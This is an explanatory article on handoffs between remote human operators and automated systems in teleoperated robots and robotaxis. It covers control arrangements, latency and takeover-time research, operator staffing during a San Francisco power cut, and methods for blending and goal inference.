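# Human-AI handoff in remote operation: when an automated system should override or assist a distant operator

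## What is remote operation, and who can be in control?

Remote operation, or teleoperation, is the control of a machine by a person who is somewhere else. Thomas Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* defines it as extending a person's ability to sense and manipulate to a distant location. People work this way when a place is dangerous, costly to reach or far away, such as a radioactive cell, the seabed or Mars. More recently, they have also done so with cars that drive on city streets with nobody at the wheel. A remote operator commands or advises a machine that they cannot see or touch directly. The machine usually also has an automated system, which is software that can act on its own and alter the commands it receives. Because both the operator and the software can move the machine, its designer has to decide which of them does so, when, and what happens if their commands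 conflict.

An operator might use a joystick and a video screen to make a robot arm pick up a cup from a kitchen table two hundred kilometres away. She sees events in the kitchen after a delay, and the arm carries out her commands after another delay. Engineers call either delay latency.

In direct remote control, the machine follows the operator's movements. If the operator of a robot arm lets her hand drift two centimetres to the left, the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of the cup. Murphy (2019) calls this manual control in *Telesystems*, the slides to a robotics textbook. The machine has no controller of its own, except perhaps an inner loop such as the one that keeps a drone steady in the air. Murphy distinguishes it from flying a model aircraft in plain view, because an operator who cannot see the machine depends on its sensors to learn how its parts are moving, what surrounds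 it and how close it is to its surroundings. The simplest form of remote driving is also manual control, because a distant person gives the steering, speed and braking commands and the car carries them out.

In shared control, the person and the automated system act at the same time, and their commands combine. The operator still pushes the joystick towards the cup, but software that has located the cup through its own camera adds a small push to the right so that the gripper reaches the correct place. According to Murphy, the person typically supplies the deliberate part of the action (go there, pick that up) and the robot supplies the fast reactions. In robotic surgery, for example, the surgeon can move the instrument from a console while software keeps the tip away from tissue that someone has marked as off limits. Engineers call this technique a virtual fixture.

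Shared control needs a rule, called arbitration, for how much each party's command counts. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes arbitration as settling "who controls what and when". One such rule splits the task so that, for example, the operator positions the gripper while the software sets its angle and grip force. Another blends the two commands into a single motion, in the simplest case as a weighted average.

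In traded control, the operator and the software take turns being in control. The operator steers the arm until it hovers over the cup and presses a button; the software closes the gripper, lifts the cup and returns control to her. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handoff. A drone pilot trades control when she takes off by hand, lets the autopilot fly a survey route and lands by hand again. One side may be in control for much longer than the other. Murphy gives the example of a Carnegie Mellon research car that travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in the mid-1990s (with people aboard, so not a remote case). The car steered itself for about 98 per cent of the distance, and people took over for stretches such as getting on and off the interstate. Murphy classes the trip as autonomous, though not fully autonomous.

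The fourth arrangement is supervision. The operator sends a goal, such as "fetch the cup", and the machine plans and makes the movements. Murphy, following Sheridan, defines it as a person occasionally giving directives to, and continually receiving information from, a computer that runs the control loop itself. NASA's Mars rovers are the usual example, since nobody can steer with a joystick across a delay of many minutes. Remote assistance for robotaxis is similar. The distant person gives information or advice, under rules that differ between companies, and the automated system does the driving. If the vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop out of traffic.

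Murphy remarks that the distinctions between these four arrangements matter less than they seem to, because control often shifts between them during a single mission. The kitchen arm could go through all four in one morning, so it would be a mistake to classify it permanently under one. But the shifting makes the distinctions matter more when we ask who was in control when the cup broke, because the answer depends on which arrangement was in force at that moment. The operator may have thought it was a different one.

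### Levels, stages and a vocabulary that will not hold still

There was no such confusion with the first modern teleoperators. Around 1945, as Sheridan recounts, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements on the far side of a radiation shield. Electrical and hydraulic drives then replaced the cables and metal tapes, closed-circuit television replaced the direct view, and the operator could sit at any distance. But distance introduced delay. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly delay disrupts remote manipulation, and the Surveyor missions to the Moon soon showed it in practice. Supervision offered a way round the problem, because a machine that closes its own control loop does not have to wait for the next command. Sheridan adds that supervision also helped where there was no delay, since a machine can react to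 a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

Once the computer did part of the work, engineers needed a way to describe how large a part. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, proposed what the field now calls levels of automation. In the form that most later authors use, there are ten:

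1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out the recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a fixed time.
7. It acts, and always reports to the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
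9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

From level 7 to level 9 of this scale, the computer's power to act stays the same, and only what the person finds out changes. So the scale has always covered whether to inform the operator, although most people read it as a measure of machine independence.

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the subject, Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. They did not set out to guide designers, though the levels are often criticized for failing to do so. The levels also fit shared control badly, because they describe one party proposing a decision and the other approving or vetoing it. In shared control, both parties push on the same arm many times a second without either proposing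 anything.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) broke the single scale into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the kitchen, the software might find every object on the table and estimate which one the operator wants, but leave her to choose the grasp and control the movement. Another system might leave her to find the object, then choose the grasp and make the movement itself. A single number for "how automated" would hide this difference, even though the two systems would fail in different ways. Unlike the 1978 scale, the model was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The paper also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing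 some of it.

Both frameworks remain useful for describing a system, but they are a weak basis for predicting how safely a person will work with it. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a special journal issue that opens with a critique by the human-factors researcher David Kaber. In a reply, Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with Kaber that models based on how humans process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments.

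The terminology has also changed. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces "shared control" to the early 1970s and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where it meant systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the motion accordingly. At that time, both shared and traded control counted as types of supervisory control. "Shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later, with projects such as the German space-robot experiment ROTEX, and researchers soon used the two terms for the same thing. Before the 2026 review, Selvaggio and other colleagues had tried in a survey to distinguish the terms again, using "shared control" when the human sets the machine's level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" when the machine adjusts it. The 2026 review drops this distinction and treats the terms as interchangeable.

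Because the terms are used loosely, a paper on "shared control" may describe a system in which the human and the machine never have control at the same time. Hagenow and colleagues examined 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 under one or the other name, and found 12 that use traded control and 14 that use supervisory control. The largest group, 49 papers, concerns assistive robots, whose users are often in the same room as the machine; 35 are medical, 11 concern drones and 8 concern space. User testing was also limited. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means no real user study, and the median among the rest was ten. The older, narrower definitions are more useful for asking who is in control. Under these, control is shared when the human and the machine have it at the same time, and traded when they take turns.

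### Assisting, overriding and taking over

The name of the arrangement does not specify what the automated system did with a particular command. The system can do three things, which both engineers and journalists tend to conflate.

An automated system assists the operator when it helps her towards her own goal. For example, if she aims a robot arm slightly left of a cup, the software moves the gripper onto it. The system overrides her when it acts against her command, by blocking or replacing it, as when she pushes the arm forward and the software stops it. It takes over when it acts in her place. For example, if the connection drops and no command arrives, the software makes the arm lower the cup to the table and fold itself away. The operator can also override the system, such as by hitting the stop button while the software is moving the arm.

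Whether a correction assists or overrides an operator depends on her goal, which the software can only estimate from her movements. With two cups on the table, the operator may want the blue one while the software estimates that she wants the red one and pulls the gripper toward it. The designers would call this assistance, and the same code helped her a minute ago, but for her it is now an override. Farhadi and colleagues note that systems typically give more help as their confidence in the estimate rises. If so, the pull in the wrong direction is strongest when the software is confident in a wrong estimate.

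Guarded motion can look like both assistance and override. Murphy describes it as a robot protecting itself from the unintended consequences of a human's directives. Suppose that a wine glass stands between the gripper and the cup, and the arm stops ten centimetres short of the cup. The automated system has overridden the operator, because she commanded the arm to move forward and it stopped. The override may have been right, since she did not want a broken glass. But somebody should have to give that reason, so it is better not to class the event as assistance.

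An override leaves the operator in control, so after the arm stops at the glass, she can steer around it. After a takeover, she needs a handoff to get control back, and she has to work out what the machine did in the meantime.

### Who may decide, who can act, who must answer

Being "in control" can mean having authority, ability or responsibility, which can be held separately. Authority is the right to make the final decision. Ability is having a clear enough view, enough time, the skill and a working connection to carry out that decision. Responsibility is having to answer for the result. A person who picks up a cup with her own hand has all three, and an operator who directly controls a remote machine over a good connection nearly does too.

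When the software does the grasping, the operator supervises. Her employer's rules give her the authority to stop the arm whenever she likes. But if the cup starts to slip, it is on the floor by the time the picture reaches her, so only the software is able to react in time. If the householder complains, the company may well hold her responsible because she was on duty. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) said that automation was creating more and more jobs like this, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

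A common answer in the design literature is to make the human the leader. Farhadi and colleagues recommend that the person set the goals, make the strategic decisions and monitor the machine, because this preserves accountability and lets her step in when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to allocate authority, but it doesn't ensure that she is able to use it. If she cannot step in in time, being the leader mainly means she takes the blame. Philosophers and lawyers have a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understands it. A system whose operator has only a stop button and a delayed image might not meet this standard.

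The operator's position gets worse if she does not know what the machine did to her commands. A correction is silent if the system does not show it to her when it happens, whether it changes her steering by two millimetres or replaces her whole movement with another. The system could show the correction with a second line on the screen that marks where her own command would have sent the gripper, or with a push against her hand. A correction is still silent if the training manual only says that the arm "provides assistance", or if it only appears in a log that an engineer opens the following week.

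By default, a remote operator gets no sign that an automated system is helping her. In an ordinary car with lane-keeping, the driver feels the wheel turn under her hands. The remote operator's joystick has no mechanical link to the robot arm, so she feels only what a designer has decided to send back. The video shows where the gripper went, but not where it would have gone without help. If she pushes a little to the left and sees the gripper land on the cup, she has good reason to think she aimed well, even if the system corrected her aim.

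Good results then no longer show the person's unassisted skill, which is how well she performs with the automated help switched off. After forty successful cups, her employer cannot tell from the record how many she would have reached alone. The results also do not show how closely her sense of agency, the feeling that she is causing what happens, matches what she in fact caused.

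## How much time does a distant operator need to take over?

Control requires both authority and ability, and distance mostly reduces ability. A driver inside a car can look through the windscreen, feel the brakes and turn her head to check a blind spot. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) point out in *Driving Through the Network* that a remote driver's awareness depends entirely on video sent over a mobile network.

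The video is already out of date when the operator sees it. It is also degraded, because a 4G connection in a moving car averages only about 3 to 8 megabits per second, so the software must compress the images heavily. In an earlier experiment that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe, the strongest compression significantly lengthened people's reaction times. The operator sees only what the cameras capture, and because her seat does not move, she has to work out from the picture alone that the car is braking hard or starting to skid. The link may also fail. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, measured mobile networks while driving on German roads. He concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much to support it at all times.

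### From milliseconds to metres

Suppose that the picture takes 250 milliseconds (ms) to reach the operator, that she needs one second to react, and that her command takes another 250 ms to reach the car. The car then travels for 1.5 seconds between an event on the road and the first effect of her response:

distance = speed × (delay of the picture + reaction time + delay of the command)

If a remote operator takes one second to react and the link adds half a second of delay, a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) covers about 20 metres before it begins to brake. At 10 mph it covers about 6.7 metres. The total stopping distance is longer, because it includes the braking itself. A driver inside the car would also need the second to react, so the link accounts for a third of the distance covered before braking, or 6.7 metres at 30 mph and 2.2 metres at 10 mph.

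Driving slowly is the simplest remedy for latency. Neumeier designed a support system that recommends a lower speed as the delay grows and also accounts for braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and curves in the road. A predictive display can also help by showing the operator where the vehicle will be rather than where it was. But it can only make predictions from what the cameras have already seen, so it can't show a child who has just stepped out from behind a van.

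The 250 ms in the example is a real figure. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives the one-way latencies the companies provided. The last column below adds the two directions, assuming they are equal where a company gave a single figure. A dash means that the report quotes no number.

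| Company | Average, one way | Worst case, one way | Average, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | – | 300 ms |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | – | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 400 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – | 380 ms |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – | – |

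The senator's office warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The warning is based on a simulator study that Neumeier and five co-authors published in 2019, and which his thesis reprints. Twenty-eight people with an average age of 27 sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors. They drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between other cars. They did each task once with no added delay, once with 150 ms added each way and once with 300 ms added each way. The simulator itself added about another 67 ms.

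On the slalom, the drivers' typical speed fell from 20 km/h without added delay to 18 km/h with the shorter delay and 15 km/h with the longer one. They also left the lane significantly more often with the longer delay. On the winding road, only the longer delay clearly made them hold their lane less steadily. Parking, at around 4 km/h, did not differ significantly between any of the delays, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The drivers' median score for overall workload rose from 4.5 without added delay to 7.5 with the shorter delay and 13 with the longer one. By the end, they were less confident than before that they could drive a car remotely.

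Neumeier and his co-authors judged that trained operators could probably handle a round-trip delay below 300 ms, or 150 ms each way. The senator's office compares the 300 ms limit with one-way delays, which makes the companies look better than a round-trip comparison would. For the round trip, only May Mobility's average delay is below the limit, and the delay for Waymo's US operators is exactly 300 ms.

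But the limit is less certain than the warning suggests. None of the 28 participants were trained operators, so any conclusion about what trained operators can handle is an extrapolation. The simulated weather was always sunny and there was no moving traffic. Traffic might have made even the shorter delay dangerous. Neumeier calls the results first tendencies. Above all, the study tested remote driving, while most of these companies say that their operators give advice and do not steer. The senator's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. Tesla told the senator that its operators can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph, but did not give its latency, which is the figure that would matter most.

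The companies may also have counted only part of the delay. The report describes latency as the time that vehicle and operator take to communicate, which may leave out the delay from the camera, the video compression and the screen. These can add more delay than the network. In the simulator that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues built, which ran on a single computer, 413 ms passed between a turn of the steering wheel and the resulting change on the screen, before they had added any network delay.

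They then had 25 people take over from an automated car in awkward situations, including a box rolling across the road, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. Except in the best-case drive, the total delay ranged from about 500 to 700 ms. With the longer delay, drivers corrected their steering more often. Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were rare and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a sevenfold rise. With better video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case even at the longer delay, but they could not show this for poor video. They also report that heart rate rose under delay and propose that an interface could monitor it. However, their table shows the interval between heartbeats lengthening as heart rate rises. Both can hardly be true,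 so the heart data deserve little weight.

### How long people take to get back in

The one-second reaction time in the example above assumes that the operator was already watching this car with her hands on the controls. If she has to be called in, the link delay is a small part of the total takeover time.

Takeover time is the interval between a request to take control and the person's first deliberate response. Nearly all the measurements come from people sitting inside the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. At 30 mph, a car would travel 25 metres in the shortest of those times and 345 metres in the longest. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang,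 Calvert and van Lint, 2025) quotes a range of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and another of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds from a review of 129 studies. Some takeovers last much longer than most, so the average is a poor guide to how long the system may have to wait for the slowest people.

Designers nevertheless tend to give everyone the same amount of time. Many experiments allow seven seconds between the takeover request and the hazard, and Mercedes-Benz allows ten on the road. Liang and colleagues tested the seven-second allowance on 57 drivers in a simulator. Each driver did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h, then had to take over on request and steer round a crash ahead. All of them avoided an accident, but they generally wanted more than seven seconds. In denser traffic, they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less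 safe.

Performance seemed to depend on the time left over once a driver had regained control, which the researchers call the takeover buffer. It improved as the buffer grew and levelled off at five to six seconds. They therefore propose an adaptive time budget, in which the system predicts how long this driver will need in this situation, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. If the system predicts four seconds, the driver would get 9.3 seconds.

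Adapting the time budget to a driver's predicted takeover time is sensible, but the rule needs work because it can give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 gets only 8.4. The adaptive budget matched drivers' stated preferences with an average error 13 per cent smaller than that of the fixed seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues had derived the buffers from those same preferences, so some improvement was expected. No driver has yet experienced the adaptive budget, because everyone in the experiment got seven seconds.

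For a remote operator, one would have to add the delays of the link:

time needed = delay of the picture + takeover time + delay of the command + buffer

With a takeover time of four seconds and a link delay of 250 ms each way, the total is 9.8 seconds, or about 130 metres at 30 mph. The link contributes only half a second. The takeover time and the buffer are the uncertain terms, because both come from people who were sitting in the car. The remote-driving experiments described above do not reduce this uncertainty, because they measured how well people drove once in control, not how long they took to take over.

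Some of the in-car findings probably apply to remote operators too. Their takeover times should also vary widely, and the type of hazard should matter. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared simulator takeovers with a pedestrian in the way to takeovers with a crash ahead. The pedestrian produced longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the hazard affected how people drove more than whether they had been holding a conversation or doing a memory task did. A remote operator is likely to meet difficult hazards more often, since the car calls her when its software is stuck.

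Takeover times measured in cars are harder to apply to remote operators. A driver who looks up from her phone has already been travelling on that road in that weather, while an operator may be seeing the street for the first time, through compressed video. However, the operator is at work, trained for the task and sitting at a console, unlike a commuter watching a film. The in-car times look more like a lower limit than an estimate, but this is a judgement that an experiment with professional operators could overturn.

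### How a handoff goes wrong

An operator can have her hands on the controls without understanding what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Suppose an operator joins a car that has stopped behind a delivery van. She can see the van at once, but she can't tell from the current picture whether it has just pulled up or has been there for twenty minutes, which affects whether she should go round it. A replay of the last ten seconds would help, but watching it would take up to ten seconds.

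The danger also continues after control has passed. Wang and Zhou analysed recordings from real roads of drivers taking over from assistance systems that steer and keep their distance while the driver watches. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. These drivers were already watching the road, and most had stepped in on their own initiative, so a person who has just been called in might well do worse.

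Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, modeled why takeovers can be hazardous in the first seconds. Their model assumes that the driver has uncertain estimates of distance, a strong aversion to objects that grow quickly in the field of view, and a lag between deciding and acting. It adjusts all three to the individual as it observes her first steering and pedal movements. In tests with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than a version that did not adjust. All three factors also matter in remote driving, where compressed video makes distances harder to judge, the camera and screen change how fast objects appear to grow, and the link adds to the lag. Sun and colleagues want the vehicle to use such predictions to correct unsafe commands, which might mean overriding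 the person only a second or two after giving her control.

Delay can also make a handoff fail by making it harder for a distant operator to know who is in control. This can be unclear even when the driver is in the car. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to brake or steer before the system switched off. If signals take 250 ms each way, a remote operator who presses the button to take control waits half a second for the vehicle's confirmation, and until it arrives she cannot tell whether she is driving. If she assumes too early that she is, she may think her steering has no effect and turn the wheel further. When she hands control back, she may let go of the controls because she believes the automated system has resumed, while the vehicle is still waiting for her next command. The usual protection is to require whoever has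 control to keep it until the other side confirms that it has taken over, but this works only if the screen always shows who has control.

Even when both sides agree, the commands can jump. Imagine that the car is halfway round a bend with its front wheels turned ten degrees, and the operator's steering wheel is pointing straight ahead. If control passes to her in an instant, the front wheels swing back to the centre and the car leaves the bend. Engineers can soften the jump by fading from one command to the other:

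steering = (1 − a) × automated system's command + a × operator's command

Here, a rises from 0 to 1 over a second or so. Halfway through, the car steers at five degrees, which is too little for the bend and is not what either the operator or the automated system commanded. It would be better to have a motor turn the operator's wheel to ten degrees before the switch, so that the steering angle doesn't jump. She would still be steering to match a bend that she sees a quarter of a second late.

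Most of these difficulties shrink if the vehicle stops first. According to the industry standard for driving automation, a highly automated vehicle that cannot continue has to reach a minimal risk condition before it switches off its automated control. A remote operator can then take over a stationary car, with no bend or closing gap to react to. If she takes 25 seconds to understand the scene, the result is a delay rather than danger, provided that the car has stopped somewhere harmless and an operator is free.

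### One operator, many machines

Remote assistance makes commercial sense because one person can look after many vehicles. The number depends on how often each vehicle needs help and for how long. The companies do not publish these figures, and all seven refused to tell the senator's office how often their operators step in, so the following numbers are invented.

A company has 300 cars. Each sends one request an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute, on average. That makes five requests a minute, enough to keep five operators constantly busy. The company employs eight, so each covers 37 or 38 cars and is busy five eighths of the time.

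If each operator handled only her own fixed group of cars, a car would wait on average 100 seconds for her attention. (This is the standard result for a queue in which requests arrive at random and vary in length.) If all eight operators instead answered requests from the whole fleet, with whoever was free taking the next one, the average wait would drop to about three seconds with the same staff and workload. A company therefore has little reason not to pool its operators. But pooling also means that the operator who responds has probably never seen the car before, which makes its situation harder to understand.

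The calculation assumes that the cars get into difficulty independently of each other. If an event affects the whole city and quadruples the request rate to four an hour for each moving car, 20 requests arrive every minute. The eight operators can answer only eight, so the backlog at first grows by 12 cars a minute. After ten minutes, about 90 cars are stationary, and the next car to stop waits about ten minutes for an operator, compared with three seconds at the normal request rate. The backlog stops growing only because stationary cars send no new requests. It levels off with 120 cars moving and 180 stationary, each of these for more than 22 minutes.

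On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Videos showed Waymo robotaxis stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, while other cars swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is Waymo's own account of the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they may occasionally request a confirmation from a person first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo writes that the power cut "created a concentrated spike in these requests", and that the resulting backlog led in some cases to delays that added to the congestion. The post omits the number of requests, the number of operators on duty and the length of the waits, so nobody outside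 the company can check whether the staffing was reasonable. Waymo also blames most of the gridlock on the outage itself. Even so, its account describes the same mechanism as the calculation, in which a check that takes almost no time when one signal is broken becomes a bottleneck when thousands are.

More operators would have helped, but a company that staffed for its worst day would leave most of them idle on other days. The order in which operators answer requests also matters. According to a comment from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If car A is blocking car B, answering B first achieves nothing. An operator who sees one car at a time can't know this, and the comment suggests that treating each vehicle as independent may make such a blockage hard to clear.

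Waymo responded to a shortage of human attention by reducing the number of requests and letting its cars decide more on their own. It had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days, and it is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is probably the right response to this queue, but it also removes a human check, and the post includes no figures on how often that check had caught a mistake.

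### When the link drops

A machine waiting in a queue will eventually reach an operator, but it may not if the connection fails. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand what it will do without her. A robot arm can freeze. A drone can hover or circle until the link returns, or fly back to where it took off. Several robotaxi companies told the senator's office that their vehicles are often designed to seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot reach an operator in time.

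None of these fallbacks is safe everywhere. Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, though fine in a car park. A drone that circles drains its battery, and one that flies home may encounter a crane put up since that morning. The senator's office also points out that a vehicle must be able to pull over without guidance. A car that asked for help because it could not get past an obstruction may be unable to reach the kerb.

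The automated system also has to decide whether the link has dropped. May Mobility's average delay is 100 to 140 ms, but its worst case is 500 ms. If a remotely driven car with similar delays treated the link as lost after 300 ms without a new command, it would brake for brief network delays. If it waited a full second, it would travel 13 metres at 30 mph on the operator's last command, which might have been to accelerate. The operator cannot make this decision for the car when it arises, because her instruction would have to travel over the failed link.

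A slow link creates the same need. An operator may see a clear road and tell the car to go, but a cyclist may ride into its path before her message arrives. She made no mistake, but only the automated system can compare her instruction with the road as it is now. Zoox told the senator's office that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on out-of-date information if that guidance conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk. A vehicle can do this only if its designers have given it the authority to reject the operator's instructions.

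## How does a machine change a person's command?

An automated system allowed to alter an operator's commands needs a rule for doing so. It can average the operator's command with its own, estimate the operator's goal and act on that estimate, replace commands it scores as poor, or block only those that would cause harm. Engineers often combine these methods.

### Averaging the two commands

Blending, the weighted average of the two commands, is one of the most common methods:

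executed command = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The weight α runs from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the software does. If α is 0.8 and the operator steers 10° left while the software steers 2° right, then the car steers 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4° left. It goes almost straight, although the operator asked for a clear left turn. To get a 5° left turn, the operator would have to steer 33° left.

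With a slightly higher weight, five sixths, the two commands would cancel exactly and the machine would stop. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) proves that the operator can get it moving again by giving a different command, except in contrived cases such as software that opposes every command she could give in exactly the cancelling proportion. The proof doesn't guarantee that the machine will move where she wants.

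Many older techniques turn out to be special cases of blending, as Dragan and Srinivasa point out there and in a later journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). A force field that pushes a gripper away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α. A takeover near the target is a blend in which α jumps from 0 to 1. What distinguishes the techniques is how they set the weight, and Dragan and Srinivasa propose tying it to the software's confidence that it has identified the right goal. In their experiment, confidence depended on how close the predicted target was:

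confidence = max(0, 1 − distance to target ÷ D)

D is the distance from the target beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. "Timid" assistance raises α with confidence up to a ceiling, so the operator always keeps some control. "Aggressive" assistance takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students try both. A camera system tracked each student's body, and a robot arm copied the student's arm movements to grasp one of two objects on a table. The target was always the farther object. In half of the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the correct target. In the other half, the robot treated the nearer object as the target until the student's arm came closer to the correct one. Some tasks were harder because the target lay at the limit of what the interface could reach.

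A task took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds and a hard target added 22.9. Tasks took 19.4 seconds longer overall with aggressive assistance than with timid assistance, but that average is misleading because the experiment made the robot wrong half of the time. When the robot was right and the target was hard to reach, every student was faster with aggressive assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases, which implies that a wrong aggressive prediction lost about five times as much time as a right one saved.

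The 16 per cent figure should not be applied to other systems, because it comes from eight students and one kind of mistake, which they could quickly correct by moving towards the other object. The asymmetry behind it is more likely to hold elsewhere, because an operator must notice and undo a wrong prediction, while a right one only shortens a movement already under way.

The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster, though some chose timid assistance on easy tasks because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in aggressive mode without realising they were no longer in control.

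Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set α to 1 minus the probability that the machine will fail, instead of basing it on confidence in the goal. Their robot had to put a peg into a hole, given only the hole's approximate position. Far from the hole, the machine did nearly all the steering. As the peg came closer, an error in the assumed position mattered more, so the person, who could see the hole through a camera, got more control. Dragan and Srinivasa's rule does the opposite and gives the machine more control near the target. Both can be right, because Dragan and Srinivasa's rule deals with uncertainty about which object the person wants, while the peg robot's rule deals with uncertainty about where the object is.

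In the peg task, the weight shifted rapidly back and forth between the person and the machine when they disagreed strongly near the hole, and Owan and colleagues had to smooth it with a filter. The shared system then tolerated position errors more than five times as large as the fully automatic one could. Their formula for several independent causes of failure appears to be mistaken. It multiplies the failure probabilities and subtracts the product from 1, so two causes with a 50 per cent chance each would give the machine a weight of 0.75, although the chance that neither occurs is only 0.25.

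Whatever sets the weight, averaging can combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose a wine glass stands between the gripper and the cup. The operator steers round it to the left, and the software has planned a route round it to the right. The average of the two routes goes through the glass, so software that blends the commands without checking the result will knock it over.

### Estimating the goal

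The software needs to know the operator's goal before it can compute its part of the blended command. Asking her would slow her down, and she may not be able to specify exactly where she wants to put something, so most systems infer the goal from her movements. They usually do this with Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a movement given a goal into the probability of the goal given the movement.

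Take a blue cup and a red cup, each 50 cm from the gripper and at first equally likely. The operator moves the gripper 10 cm, which leaves it 41 cm from the blue cup and 46 cm from the red one. If she wants the blue cup, her whole route will be at least 51 cm long, a detour of 1 cm. If she wants the red one it will be at least 56 cm, a detour of 6 cm. People rarely take long detours, so the software assumes that the likelihood of a movement falls exponentially with the detour, for example as e^(−detour ÷ 5 cm). That gives 0.82 for the blue cup and 0.30 for the red, and Bayes' rule combines them:

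P(blue | movement) = (0.82 × 0.5) ÷ (0.82 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.73

After another 10 cm in roughly the same direction, with 32 cm left to the blue cup and 44 cm to the red, the probability of blue rises to 0.92.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested a simple version of this method, which used the whole movement, on the recordings from their experiment. It identified the correct object for much more of each trial than a rule that always picks the nearest object. The comparison was unfair to the nearest-object rule because the target was always the further object, but they estimate that their method would have done better anyway. It did less well when they added imaginary objects to the scenes. If one object lies behind another, a person reaching for the near one is also moving towards the far one, so a small wobble can shift the estimate to the far one. Some students also moved one joint at a time,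 which turned a deliberate reach into a long detour.

The method needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people move towards them, and it can fail if either is wrong. If the list contains only two cups and the operator is reaching for a spoon, the probabilities of the cups still add up to 100 per cent, so the software may assign a high probability to one of them.

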